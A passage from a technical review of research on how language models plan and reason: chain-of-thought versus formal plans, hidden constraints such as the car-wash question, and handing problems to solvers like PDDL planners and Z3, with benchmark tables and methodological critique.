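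- The model answers directly.
- The model writes an ordinary chain of thought.
- The model writes a formal plan and then answers at once.
- The model writes a formal plan and then works through it step by step in text.
- The model writes a formal plan and a program runs it.

For arithmetic, the plan is a Python program and the last setting uses Gao and colleagues' method, PAL. The plan for the shopping problem could be:

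```
apple = 2
pear = 1.5 * apple
total = 2 * apple + 2 * pear
```

With PAL, the Python interpreter computes the total. In the third setting, the model has to answer from these lines without writing down the price of a pear.

For logic questions, the last setting uses SatLM, a method from Ye and colleagues. The model translates the text into logical statements, such as "every map is fragile" and "item 12 is a map", and Z3 determines what follows from them. To test whether item 12 is fragile, Z3 can add the statement that it isn't. The three statements can't all be true, so item 12 must be fragile.

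The table averages the scores of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini. GSM8K-Hard consists of the GSM8K word problems with larger numbers. ContextHub and FOLIO contain logic questions in everyday language. Deductive questions ask what follows from given facts, and abductive ones ask for the explanation of an outcome.

| Questions | Direct answer (%) | Plan, then direct answer (%) | CoT (%) | Plan, then CoT (%) | Plan, then tool (%) |
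|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 26 | 28 | 83 | 78 | 81 |
| GSM8K-Hard | 8 | 10 | 38 | 38 | 60 |
| ContextHub, deductive | 44 | 53 | 61 | 61 | 84 |
| ContextHub, abductive | 44 | 51 | 51 | 55 | 70 |
| FOLIO | 62 | 61 | 63 | 63 | 59 |

On GSM8K, writing a Python plan and then answering immediately added about 2 points to the direct-answer score, while an ordinary chain of thought added 57. Besides the givens and the goal, a Python plan specifies every operation and the order to perform them in, but the models couldn't carry out those operations without writing down the results.

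Results on GSM8K-Hard support this reading. Its problems use larger numbers, which make the calculation harder without changing the plan. The tool scored 2 points below chain-of-thought on the original problems and 22 points above it on the harder ones.

The logic results are less clear. On the deductive questions, the plan alone produced on average about half the gain of a chain of thought, but it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 23.0 to 55.8 percent and lowered Mistral 7B's from 59.2 to 45.8. On the abductive questions, the plan alone matched a chain of thought mainly because Mistral's score more than doubled. The claim that most of the gain comes from carrying out the steps is therefore well supported for arithmetic but only partly supported for logic.

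The tool scored highest in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, but in none of the four that used FOLIO. On FOLIO, 17 to 47 percent of the formal statements failed to run, depending on the model, and the researchers replaced each failure with a random guess. Llama 3.1 70B had a failure rate of 16.7 percent and a final score of 70.0 percent. FOLIO questions have three possible answers, so if a third of the guesses were right, the statements that ran gave the correct answer about 77 percent of the time. That is higher than the model's score in any other setting, although the statements that ran may have belonged to easier questions.

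The most relevant comparison for choosing a prompt is between a chain of thought alone and a plan followed by a chain of thought. Adding the plan made almost no difference on three of the five sets, raised scores by 4 points on one, and lowered them by 6 on GSM8K, where Mistral 7B lost 11. With these models, a formal statement was useful mainly when a program read it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and their plans were in code or logical notation, so the experiment doesn't show whether a list in plain words would help a newer model.

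### Restating the question for newer models

Plan-and-Solve, a prompt from 2023, tells the model to list the important conditions and the objective in words before it starts to reason. Struppek and colleagues tried it on Qwen3 reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters and found no noticeable difference from "think step by step" in accuracy or length. A similar prompt called CoRe made no difference either. This is probably because reasoning models restate the problem unprompted. The sample trace for the shopping problem begins by restating the question and the price of each fruit.

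Focused Chain-of-Thought goes further by splitting the work into two requests. In the first, a model extracts the relevant facts and the question into a numbered list, without solving anything. In the second, a model receives only this list and reasons from it step by step, citing the facts it uses. In the main test, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the lists and the Qwen3 models reasoned from them.

The lists made the reasoning much shorter. On SVAMP, a set of easy word problems, the Qwen3 models generated about a third as many tokens as with "think step by step". On GSM-Hard (another name for GSM8K-Hard) and MATH-500, they generated about half as many. The largest model went from roughly 4,400 tokens per MATH-500 problem to 2,300, while a list averaged 126 tokens. Accuracy stayed about the same, except that the smallest model did slightly worse and the larger ones did better on GSM-Hard.

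However, the accuracy measure could hide a moderate loss, because it counts a problem as solved if at least one of five replies is correct. A model with an 80 percent chance of solving a problem on each try will solve it at least once in five tries 99.97 percent of the time. At 70 percent per try, the figure is still 99.8 percent. The token savings are therefore better established than the claim that accuracy didn't fall. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition whose questions are already terse, accuracy fell slightly, but each set had only 30 problems.

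Replacing the numbers in a story, as GSM-Hard does, can make the story implausible or the answer negative. With the ordinary prompt, the models sometimes treated a large number as a typo. With the list, they still identified the number as odd but used it as given, which explains the gain on GSM-Hard. Struppek and colleagues expect that telling the models to take the numbers literally would work as well.

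A model that writes its own plan also has to choose a format for it. In Self-Discover, a 2024 method, a model picks useful ways of reasoning from a menu, adapts them to the task and arranges them as a plan in JSON, a notation of labeled fields. It then fills in the fields for each problem. In *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover*, Gunasekara and Ratnayake (2025) had models write a new plan for every problem, either in JSON or in ordinary prose.

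Models scored higher with prose plans than with JSON plans in every comparison. On 200 competition mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 405B scored 63.5 percent with JSON and 75.5 percent with prose, and Mistral Large scored 67.5 and 76.5 percent. The differences were 2 to 3 points on BIG-Bench Hard and about 6 on T4D, where the model has to infer what characters in a story know and decide who needs help. This fits the five-setting experiment, in which code or logic rarely helped a model that had to solve the problem itself.

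JSON plans don't always do worse, though. The best scores on T4D, 100 percent for Llama and 96.6 percent for Mistral, came from the original method, in which the model wrote a single JSON plan for the whole task after seeing ten sample problems. When the problems are all alike, having one good plan may matter more than its format. Gunasekara and Ratnayake didn't test ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, so their results show which kind of plan works better but not whether planning first helps.

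### A requirement that nobody states

In all these tests, the question contains nearly everything the model needs. A question that spread online in February 2026 leaves more for the model to infer. Someone wants to wash a car, and the car wash is a short distance away. Should they walk or drive? Many models recommended walking because the distance is short, overlooking that the car has to be there.

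Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put this question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with several system prompts, 20 times each. None of the answers recommended driving when the model had no system prompt or only the role of expert advisor. Jo then added STAR to the role. STAR is a job-interview scheme in which the answer covers the situation, task, action and result in that order. With this combination, 17 of the 20 answers were correct.

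In all 17 correct replies, the task line was about getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it was mainly about the person. Supplying facts was less effective than asking the model to state the task. When the prompt omitted STAR but included a user profile saying that the car was parked in the driveway, the model was right only 6 times.

STAR could have worked just by making the model write more before it answered. Jo didn't test a plain "think step by step" prompt, but the median reply took 7.6 seconds with the role alone and 7.9 seconds with STAR, so the replies were probably similar in length. The order of the text may have differed, because a model with only a role can recommend walking first and spend the rest of the reply defending it.

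The follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), shows that the method can fail inside a longer prompt. The short STAR prompt scored 100 out of 100 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Inside a prompt of more than 60 lines for an interview coaching product, the same STAR instructions scored 0 out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. The long prompt also told the model to lead with specifics, which Jo believes made it state its conclusion first. In a manual test, one reply opened with "Short answer: Walk" and then worked out that the car had to go too.

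This resembles Wei and colleagues' finding that reasoning written after the answer doesn't help. But the long prompt differed from the short one in many other ways, so the order of the reply may not be the only cause. Jo also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so it's unclear how much of the perfect score is due to the prompt.

For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that can't work as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling an electric car at a petrol station, and added numbers that make them look like calculation problems. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, correctly objecting to 54.8 percent of the requests. The researchers kept requests that a strong model had already failed, so this figure doesn't show how often such failures happen in everyday use.

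They then tried three added instructions on two of the models. One told the model to check first whether the task was feasible, another required an explicit verdict on feasibility before going on, and the third warned that the request might contain an impossible premise. All three helped, the open-ended check most and the compulsory verdict least, perhaps because the models sometimes wrote the verdict as a formality and then did not act on it. Even without these instructions, models often identified a problem and carried on anyway. GLM-5.1 did so on 44 percent of the requests.

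Every request in this collection is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. An instruction to look for problems might therefore raise the score by making the model object more often, without making it better at telling possible tasks from impossible ones.

### Hidden constraints or more reasoning?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, designed a test that general suspicion can't pass. They wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by a word or two. In one version, an unstated requirement rules out the tempting choice. In the other, the requirement is gone and the tempting choice is right, as it would be for someone who only wanted to buy a gift card at the car wash. Human raters confirmed the better choice in both versions. The measure, selectivity, is

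S = p(A) − p(R)

where p(A) is how often the model makes the cautious choice when the requirement applies, and p(R) is how often it does so when the requirement has been removed. A model that always says "drive" scores 0, and one that always responds to the requirement scores 1.

The researchers added three instructions in turn: think step by step, list the conditions the goal depends on, and break the goal into steps or resources. The table shows the change in selectivity, in percentage points, compared with the same model without added instructions.

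| Model | Think step by step | List the conditions | Break down the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −1.9 | −5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.1 | −4.4 | −1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −1.3 | +2.7 | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.4 | −1.0 | +4.1 |

Only DeepSeek-R1's gain from breaking down the goal remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 12 combinations. Listing the conditions made GPT-5.4 choose the cautious option 4.9 points more often when there was no reason for caution, and hardly changed its answers when there was a reason.

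GPT-5.4 made the right choice in only 47 percent of its replies to the 16 questions of the car-wash kind, where some object has to be at the destination. It was almost never wrong on the other 84 questions when a requirement applied. Each instruction raised its accuracy over all 100 questions by 0.4 points. If it continued to get the other 84 right, its accuracy on the car-wash kind rose by only about 2.5 points.

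Stating the hidden requirement in the prompt worked much better than asking the model to list the conditions itself. When Li and colleagues added a clause saying, for example, that a couch is too heavy to carry, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy rose from 87.4 to 98.4 percent. An irrelevant clause about the couch's color had no such effect. Asking the same model to list the conditions lowered its accuracy by 3.1 points, so that instruction doesn't reliably expose the hidden requirement.

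The question format may have worked against the instructions, because it required the choice on the first line of the reply. If that rule still applied when the model was told to list conditions before answering, any visible list would have come after the choice, too late to affect it. Hidden reasoning could still have helped, but the test would be weak evidence about lists that a model writes before it answers. Jo's prompt had the model write the task before the action, which might explain part of the difference between the two results.

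The remaining evidence doesn't support "more reasoning" as a general explanation. Focused Chain-of-Thought kept accuracy roughly level while using half the text or less, so its list must do something other than add length. But that test involved requirements stated in the question, and the clearest benefit was shorter output.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare a plain step-by-step prompt with a goal-first prompt on paired questions like those of Li and colleagues. With both prompts, the model would have to give its answer last, after about the same number of tokens. If restating the goal exposes hidden constraints, the goal-first prompt should do better when a requirement applies and no worse when it doesn't. If restating the goal only adds reasoning, the two prompts should score the same.

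A second test could edit Jo's task lines. Researchers would change "get your car to the car wash" to "get to the car wash" in a correct reply and let the model continue from there. If the model then recommends walking, the wording of the goal affects the answer, and the match Jo found is more than a coincidence.

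## Formulating for a solver compared with solving directly

In Sprague and colleagues' five-setting experiment, a formal plan was useful mainly when a program carried it out. Other researchers have compared having the model formulate a problem for a solver with having it solve the whole problem itself, and their results conflict. Using a solver solved several times as many problems in some studies but usually did worse in others, even when the model could correct its code.

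### From a description to a checked plan

Liu and colleagues demonstrated LLM+P, their 2023 method, on a home robot with one gripper. A user asked it to move a mustard bottle from the coffee table to the pantry and to throw away an empty soup can on the side table. A complete pipeline for such a request has up to six steps:

1. The model receives a description in ordinary language, including the rules, the distances and the goal.
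2. The model writes the formal statement. In this case it writes lines such as `(at soup-can side-table)`, states the goal and asks for the lowest total cost.
3. A solver searches for a plan that satisfies the statement.
4. A program or the model turns the solver's output into readable instructions or robot commands.
5. A validator carries out the plan under the true rules and checks whether it reaches the goal.
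6. If the code fails to run, the model may receive the error message and revise the code.

In the planner's plan, the robot stopped at the side table on its way to the pantry, put down the bottle, threw away the can and picked the bottle up again, for a total cost of 22. In the model's own plan, the robot took the bottle to the pantry first and then went back for the can, for a total cost of 31. Both plans achieve the goal, so a validator that checks only the goal would accept either.

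The fifth step is mostly useful for research, because a validator needs a correct formal version of the problem, and anyone who already has one can give it straight to the solver. In ordinary use, the only automatic feedback is usually an error message or a report that no solution exists, and a wrongly stated rule may trigger neither, as in the seating puzzle.

### LLM+P in 2023

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 20 problems in each of seven planning domains. In one condition GPT-4 wrote the plan itself after seeing an example problem with its plan, and in the other it wrote a PDDL problem file after seeing an example problem with its file. The table gives the number of problems with a correct plan, whether or not it was the shortest.

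| Domain | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with planner |
|---|---|---|
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 0 | 20 |
| Blocksworld | 6 | 18 |
| Floortile (painting tiles) | 0 | 0 |
| Grippers (carrying objects between rooms) | 10 | 20 |
| Storage (moving crates) | 5 | 17 |
| Termes (building with blocks) | 0 | 4 |
| Tyreworld (changing tires) | 3 | 18 |
| Total of 140 | 24 | 97 |

GPT-4's own plans failed mainly because it ignored preconditions. In Barman, for instance, it reused shot glasses without cleaning them. Tree-of-thought search solved only 5 of the 140 problems because it called the model so often that it usually reached the 200-second time limit. The study didn't include an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt.

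The planner also had a time limit, within which it solved only 4 of the Barman problems and 2 of the Tyreworld ones when it had to guarantee the best plan. The higher figures in the table come from a faster setting that accepts any valid plan. In Floortile, GPT-4 left the connections between tiles out of its files, so the planner correctly reported that the robots couldn't move.

In the second condition, GPT-4 had an expert's domain file and an example problem file to imitate. Without the example, it solved none of the 140 problems through the planner. The 2023 result therefore shows that GPT-4 could write a problem file by following an example, for a domain that someone else had already formalized.

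### Formulating in stages

Hao, Zhang and Fan (2024), in *Planning Anything with Rigor*, tried to remove this help. Their method, LLMFP, which they developed at MIT and presented at the 2025 ICLR conference, needs neither a domain file nor an example from the task at hand. It treats every planning problem as constrained optimization: find values x that

minimize f(x), subject to g(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) = 0

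One of the problems concerns a company that buys coffee beans from three suppliers, roasts them at two facilities and ships the coffee to three cafés. Here x is the list of amounts to ship and roast, and f(x) is the total cost. The condition g(x) ≤ 0 covers limits, such as a supplier's capacity, and h(x) = 0 covers balances, such as a facility roasting exactly the beans it receives. A user might ask what happens if demand at one café rises by 23 percent.

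Some constraints are so obvious that nobody states them. If the model omits the requirement that shipments be at least zero, the solver can reduce costs by setting a coffee shipment to a negative amount. LLMFP therefore first prompts the model to check the decision variables in pairs for unstated relations. The model next describes each variable in a structured list, then writes Python code for Z3. After the code runs, the model checks whether the result makes sense and rewrites the step that caused any fault it finds. LLMFP allows up to five attempts at working code and up to five rounds of self-assessment.

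The table gives the percentage of problems for which each method found the best possible plan. The five optimization tasks include the coffee problem, and the four multi-step tasks include Blocksworld and its disguised version.

| Method | GPT-4o, optimization | GPT-4o, multi-step | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, optimization | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without requested reasoning | 0.7 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 38.9 |
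| Chain-of-thought | 4.3 | 30.9 | 4.2 | 45.9 |
| Python, any method | 31.1 | 0.1 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| Z3 code, single request | 2.7 | 1.0 | 62.4 | 0.0 |
| LLMFP | 79.1 | 87.5 | 80.7 | 91.8 |

Chain-of-thought prompting changed scores only slightly compared with direct answering, by −1.1 to +7.0 points, while LLMFP scored 46 to 77 points higher than chain-of-thought. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model that planned without a solver, scored 29.7 percent on the optimization tasks and 68.1 percent on the multi-step ones. Its average over the nine tasks was 46.7 percent, the best result without LLMFP. But MIT AeroAstro's news article about the work, *Researchers teach LLMs to solve complex planning challenges*, gives the best competing result as 39 percent.

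The single Z3 request is the closest to a one-shot formulation, and its results don't show that formulating generally works better than solving directly. GPT-4o almost always failed with it. Claude did well on the optimization tasks but solved none of the multi-step problems, including ordinary Blocksworld, where it scored 52.8 percent with chain-of-thought.

Multi-step problems are hard to write in Z3 because it has no built-in way to represent actions or time. The model has to create a separate true-or-false variable for every fact at every moment and state how each action changes them. Five blocks give 36 basic facts, so a plan of ten actions needs 36 × 11 = 396 variables for the facts alone. LLMFP's structured list has the model specify the objects, facts, actions, changes and goal in order. When Hao and colleagues removed that step, GPT-4o's average on the multi-step tasks fell from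 87.5 to 0.1 percent. Removing the self-assessment instead lowered it to 75.1 percent.

LLMFP also had far more attempts than the other methods, each of which got one request plus some help with formatting. Scoring only optimal plans also favors a solver, because a model that finds a valid but longer plan gets no credit. The comparison shows that a staged pipeline can beat a single attempt at solving, but not how much of its advantage would remain if the other methods had the same number of attempts.

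Ambiguous questions caused errors even when all the stages were used. One set of coffee questions asked what led to the decision to use a certain supplier. The expected analysis was to forbid that supplier and see how the cost changed, but a reader could just as well test a plan that requires it. Adding one worked example per question type raised accuracy on the coffee task by 24.2 points, and this set improved the most.

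### Everyday schedules

Amonkar, Le Bras and Zhang (2025), in *Natural Language Planning via Coding and Inference Scaling*, compared the two approaches on problems closer to daily life. They drew 100 problems from each of three tasks: finding a time for a meeting, arranging a trip through several cities, and meeting as many friends as possible in one day. Since many of the problems have several good answers, they checked each plan against every constraint instead of an answer key.

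DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved all the calendar problems by reasoning directly, so using a program could not improve their results. DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning training, did better with programs on calendar and meeting problems but worse on trip problems.

A later version of the paper, *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, extends the test to six models and adds logic puzzles as a fourth task. Each prompt contained one example, but only to show the answer format. Although the formalizers could revise their code up to five times, formulating did worse than solving directly in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and task according to the abstract, and in 16 according to the counts in the main text.

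Formulating lost 15 of the 24 pairings, a fairly even split. If each method had an even chance of winning every pairing, formulating would lose at least 15 about 15 percent of the time. The count is therefore better evidence that formulating has no general advantage than that it has a general disadvantage.

The later version of Amonkar and colleagues' paper concludes that formulating scaled no better than solving directly, even though the solver does the searching, which should help as problems grow. In the first version, formulating did hold up better on larger calendar and trip problems, but the accuracy of Python programs fell sharply on meeting problems with more constraints. The paper measured size by the number of constraints, and the model has to write down every one. The model's errors can therefore compound as they do in a long chain of thought, and a solver can't prevent that.

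Wrongly stated constraints caused most of the failures that remained after revision. One of the trip problems shows how easily this can happen. The traveler has seven days and wants to spend four in Madrid, three in Dublin and two in Tallinn, with a workshop in Tallinn on days 6 and 7. Direct flights connect Madrid with Dublin and Dublin with Tallinn. The stays add up to nine days because each of the two travel days counts for both cities. The solution is Madrid on days 1 to 4, Dublin on days 4 to 6 and Tallinn on days 6 and 7.

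If a model gives a solver the rule "each day belongs to one city", the solver will report that no solution exists. The report doesn't identify the bad rule, so the model may change the wrong line. A model that solves the problem directly can notice that the days don't add up and reinterpret the question without having to state the rule.

In the first version, DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than twice as many reasoning tokens before writing a Python program as before writing a plan, partly because it was still trying to solve the problem itself. Formulating a problem in one pass can therefore take more tokens than solving it directly, even though the code is short.

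### A hundred blocks

The best recent evidence for formulating comes from Jiang and colleagues, who tested models on Blocksworld problems with 5 to 100 blocks. Accuracy fell to 20 percent or less by 30 blocks for models that wrote the plan themselves. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 100 percent up to 100 blocks when it wrote a PDDL problem file instead.

As in LLM+P, the researchers supplied the domain file, so the model had to write only the objects, the starting facts and the goal. The problem descriptions were also very close to PDDL. A 100-block description lists every block that is clear, every block that is on the table, and which block is on top of which. "Block 8 is on top of block 35" becomes `(on b8 b35)`, and a model can translate the rest phrase by phrase without working out anything about the stacks. This is mostly careful copying, though doing it for hundreds of facts is still an achievement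 because one omission makes the file wrong.

The two methods were also scored differently, since a planning model had to produce the plan and a formalizer only had to match the reference file. Exact matching can make the formalizer's scores too low by rejecting equivalent files that are written differently. But it also credits files from which the solver might never have produced a plan. The 100 percent therefore measures correct translation, and the share of problems for which a user would have received a plan might be lower.

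### Short descriptions of large problems

People rarely describe a hundred objects one at a time. They might instead write that every third child in a group is allergic to gluten. Jiang and colleagues call problems worded this way "unraveling" problems, because the short description expands into a very long formal statement. They wrote such problems for four domains: Blocksworld, Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches), Elevators and Transport.

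Ordinary formulation got worse as these problems grew. The model could no longer copy, because it had to apply the pattern to each object and print every result. In the largest Transport problems, it left out large parts of the starting state.

Their remedy is to have the model write a program that prints the PDDL. For the allergies of 30 children, the program needs only a few lines:

```
for i in range(1, 31):
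    if i % 3 == 0:
        print(f"(allergic_gluten child{i})")
    else:
        print(f"(not_allergic_gluten child{i})")
```

The program only produces the problem file, and a planner still has to find the plan. Jiang and colleagues call a model that writes such a program a higher-order formalizer.

Formulating problems for a solver improved accuracy most on large problems with very compact descriptions. In Childsnack and Elevators, the models also wrote much less reasoning. However, the researchers ran each experiment only once, and all four domains come from classical planning with a fixed domain file.

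A program can also repeat one misunderstanding for every object. In one Childsnack problem, children 2 to 11 wait at the first table, children 12 to 21 at the second, and child 1 and all the others at the third. Qwen's program replaced this irregular pattern with a more natural one, filling the tables in numerical order, which put child 1 at the first table. Adding a stage in which the model reviews the pattern raised Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy in all four domains.

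### One added sentence

A compactly worded description is shorter than its formal statement. Another difficulty arises when the description contains a rule that the domain has no ready-made term for. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* tests this by adding a one-sentence constraint to each problem. The researchers wrote 100 constraints for Blocksworld and 100 for CoinCollector, a domain in which an agent walks through a house to find a coin. Some constraints change the starting state or the goal, while others restrict the actions or the states that may occur along the way.

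Suppose a rule requires moving the yellow block immediately after the red one. In ordinary PDDL, whether an action is possible depends only on the current state, which doesn't include the previous action. The model therefore has to add a fact such as "yellow is due", make it true after the red block moves, forbid every other block from moving while it is true, and make it false once yellow has moved. This means changing several actions so that they work together, whereas someone planning by hand only has to remember the rule.

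In this study the model wrote both PDDL files, given only the actions' names and parameters. A validator then ran each plan under the true rules. The table gives the percentage of correct plans for Blocksworld problems with 2 to 15 blocks. The last column is for the two-step version, in which the model adds the constraint to files it has already written. In these runs it had up to three tries to fix errors.

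| Model | Solver, no constraint | Solver, constraint | Formalizer, no constraint | Formalizer, constraint | Edits and revisions, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 | 59 | 97 | 60 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 | 54 | 69 | 40 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 92 | 48 | 65 | 39 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no thinking | 47 | 8 | 69 | 21 | 27 |
| Qwen3 32B | 61 | 28 | 16 | 16 | 24 |

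Adding a one-sentence constraint often halved accuracy, whether the model was a solver or a formalizer. Without constraints, three of these five models did clearly better as solvers, and Gemini did about equally well in both roles. With a constraint, Gemini did best when it edited PDDL and then revised it, scoring 17 points higher than when it planned directly. Most of that gain came from the edit, which brought Gemini to 74 percent before any revisions. The edit didn't help in CoinCollector, where Gemini scored 57 percent with a constraint whether it planned directly or edited PDDL.

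Formulating had its largest advantage over solving directly when everything in Blocksworld was renamed. With names such as "predicate1" and "action2", DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode solved 33 percent of the problems directly and 100 percent as a formalizer. With an added constraint, it solved 12 percent directly and 30 percent as a formalizer, so formulating still did better but failed on most problems.

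Some constraints make a problem impossible, such as a ban on stacks when the goal requires one. Models sometimes produced a plan anyway. A solver can report that no plan exists, provided the model has stated the constraint correctly.

### What the model receives

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers supplied different amounts of the formal statement. In LLM+P and in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the model described one situation in a domain whose rules were already formalized. In the study of added constraints, the model had to formalize the rules as well, and a mistake in defining one action can cause failures on every problem in the domain, even small ones.

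On Blocksworld with 50 blocks and no constraint, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100 percent as a formalizer when it was given the domain file and 72 percent when it had to write both the domain and problem files. Having to write the rules explains only part of this difference, because the rules are the same for 5 blocks as for 50, and Gemini scored 97 percent on smaller problems when it wrote both files. Writing so much in one reply may have caused errors, or the planner may have failed on correct files because the problems were so large.

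The results for planning without a solver differ even more. Gemini wrote correct plans for 97 percent of the 50-block problems in the study of added constraints, while the performance of Jiang and colleagues' planning models had already collapsed by 30 blocks. The domain file can't explain this difference. The studies generated their problems separately, so the plans may have differed in length, and different prompts or limits on reasoning could also matter.

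Mendez-Mendez (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning*, ran 13,750 trials of robotics problems such as fitting boxes into a small area. Solving them requires reasoning about geometry as well as planning a sequence of actions, because a robot can't pick up a box that another box blocks. In one condition, the model saw an example from a different domain and had to write the entire formal description. This was among the least successful ways of using a model, and many attempts failed because the description was invalid. Conventional planners working from a human-written description did at least as well as every method that used a language model, within statistical error, and were much faster.

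The trials had a five-minute limit, which affected how much reasoning helped. When models proposed plans for the conventional system to check, versions without thinking did as well as or better than versions with thinking in 129 of 132 comparisons. With a reliable checker, several quick guesses can be more useful than one carefully reasoned proposal, but only where someone has already supplied the checker's formal rules.

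### How close the wording is to the formal language

A model can translate a problem as it reads when each phrase corresponds to one formal fact. Wang and Roth's *LLMs as Translators, Not Thinkers* studied a favorable case, using problems such as finding a route that visits each of 30 delivery hubs once and returns to the start. The researchers had already chosen an algorithm for each type of problem, so the model only had to extract the connections. Translating was more accurate than chain-of-thought and used fewer tokens than a search guided by the model.

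Even here, the output format made a large difference, and models translated better when they had to rearrange the text less. The best format listed each hub's connections in the order the text mentioned them. Two others contained the same information but required the model to sort it, one into pairs and the other into an alphabetical list.

The trip problem is at the other extreme, because its text never mentions that a travel day counts twice. The coffee problem and the compact descriptions fall between the two. In the coffee problem, LLMFP prompts the model to look for unstated rules, while the compact descriptions contain all the information but need expanding. Studies that test formulation only on literal descriptions will make the method look more dependable than it would be for requests in people's own words.

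Familiar wording can also make a model a worse formalizer. Without constraints, Qwen3 32B scored 16 percent as a formalizer on ordinary Blocksworld and 85 percent on the disguised version. The older Qwen2.5 32B went from 4 to 89 percent. By contrast, most models did worse with disguised names when they wrote the plans themselves. The formalizers may have improved because unfamiliar names make a model follow the stated rules closely, while familiar ones lead it to write Blocksworld from memory and get some details wrong.

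Memorization can also inflate a score, because a model may have seen a standard problem along with its formal statement. Pellegrino and Mauro (2025) suspect in *When Words Change the Model* that this explains much of the apparent success on well-known constraint problems. To test this, they reword problems from CSPLib, a public collection, while keeping the structure the same.

### The size of the search and the strength of the model

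A solver is most useful when there are many possibilities to search. One of the calendar problems asks for a one-hour meeting between 9:00 and 17:00 for two people. If meetings start on the hour or half hour, there are only 15 possible times, and a model can check them all in a short chain of thought. Only 13:30 works for both people. Translating the two calendars into code takes at least as much care as comparing them, so formulating the problem for a solver adds a chance of error and saves almost no work.

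The coffee problem is different, because many combinations of shipments are acceptable and finding the cheapest one requires calculation. Blocksworld falls in between, because finding a valid plan takes little search but writing it out means tracking the blocks through many moves.

The study of added constraints tested the same models on small and large Blocksworld problems, so its results can show how problem size and model strength interact. These percentages are for problems without added constraints. The formalizers wrote both files in one pass.

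| Model | Solver, 2 to 15 blocks | Formalizer, 2 to 15 blocks | Solver, 50 blocks | Formalizer, 50 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 | 97 | 97 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 92 | 65 | 68 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 | 69 | 44 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69 | 39 | 10 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no thinking | 47 | 69 | 4 | 48 |
| Qwen3 32B | 61 | 16 | 4 | 11 |

For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, solving directly was better on small problems and formulating was better on large ones, though formulating's four-point lead for R1 at 50 blocks could be chance. As the number of blocks rose, the models' own plans deteriorated much faster than their formulations. Testing only small problems would therefore have led to the opposite recommendation for these models from testing only large ones.

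Gemini planned almost as well with 50 blocks as with fewer. For a model this strong, formulating must start to help only on larger problems, or on those that need the best plan and not just a valid one. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on even larger Blocksworld problems without tools, which suggests that this threshold is still rising. Qwen2.5 32B, a much weaker model, solved 3 percent of the small problems directly and 4 percent as a formalizer. The solver hardly helped because the model could seldom write a usable problem statement.

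DeepSeek-V3.2 gives the closest comparison, because its thinking mode can be turned on or off. Without thinking, it scored higher as a formalizer than as a solver, by 22 points on small problems and 44 on large ones. With thinking, it scored higher as a solver, by 27 and 39 points. Long written reasoning did much of what the planner would otherwise have done, but it didn't make the model a better formalizer. At 50 blocks, thinking raised its score as a solver from 4 to 68 percent and lowered its score as a formalizer from 48 to 29.

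## What the formulations and the reasoning behind them show

A reasoning model asked for a formulation writes a long trace first, and it can solve the problem there. Accuracy scores don't measure whether it did, because a program that prints an answer from the trace can produce the same output as one that searches for the answer. Amonkar and colleagues therefore examined the traces and programs behind 2,000 formulations by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B.

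The study used 100 problems from each of four tasks: scheduling a meeting, planning a day of visits to friends, solving logic grids, and Blocksworld with an added constraint. GPT-OSS and Qwen formulated every problem twice, once in plain Python and once in a declarative notation (PDDL for Blocksworld, Z3 for the rest). DeepSeek formulated each problem once, because the model behind its API changed during the study. The Python and Z3 prompts included an instruction to write a program that solves the problem "rather than solving it yourself in prose".

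### Solving the problem before writing the program

One problem asks for a half-hour meeting on Monday between 9:00 and 17:00 for Emily, Melissa and Frank, who doesn't want to meet after 9:30. GPT-OSS first worked out what Frank's preference means, which is a normal part of formulating. It then went through the calendars, found that all three are free from 9:00 to 9:30, and wrote down that slot as the answer. The program it wrote next checks starting times one by one against every calendar and prints the same slot.

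Amonkar and colleagues call the search through the calendars solver-like behavior. The term covers any text in the trace that assigns, tests or rules out values for the unknowns, such as the time of the meeting. Restating the data, designing the code and interpreting an unclear rule don't count. The researchers recorded whether each trace contains solver-like text, whether that text reaches a complete answer, and how much of the answer the program copies. They then compared the program's output with the trace's answer and checked the latter against the rules of the problem. In the meeting example, 28 percent of the trace is solver-like and its answer is complete and correct, but the program copies none of it.

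The traces were too long to label by hand, so another model, Gemma 4 31B, labeled them paragraph by paragraph. A person labeled 110 of the paragraphs without seeing Gemma's labels, and the two sets of labels matched on 103.

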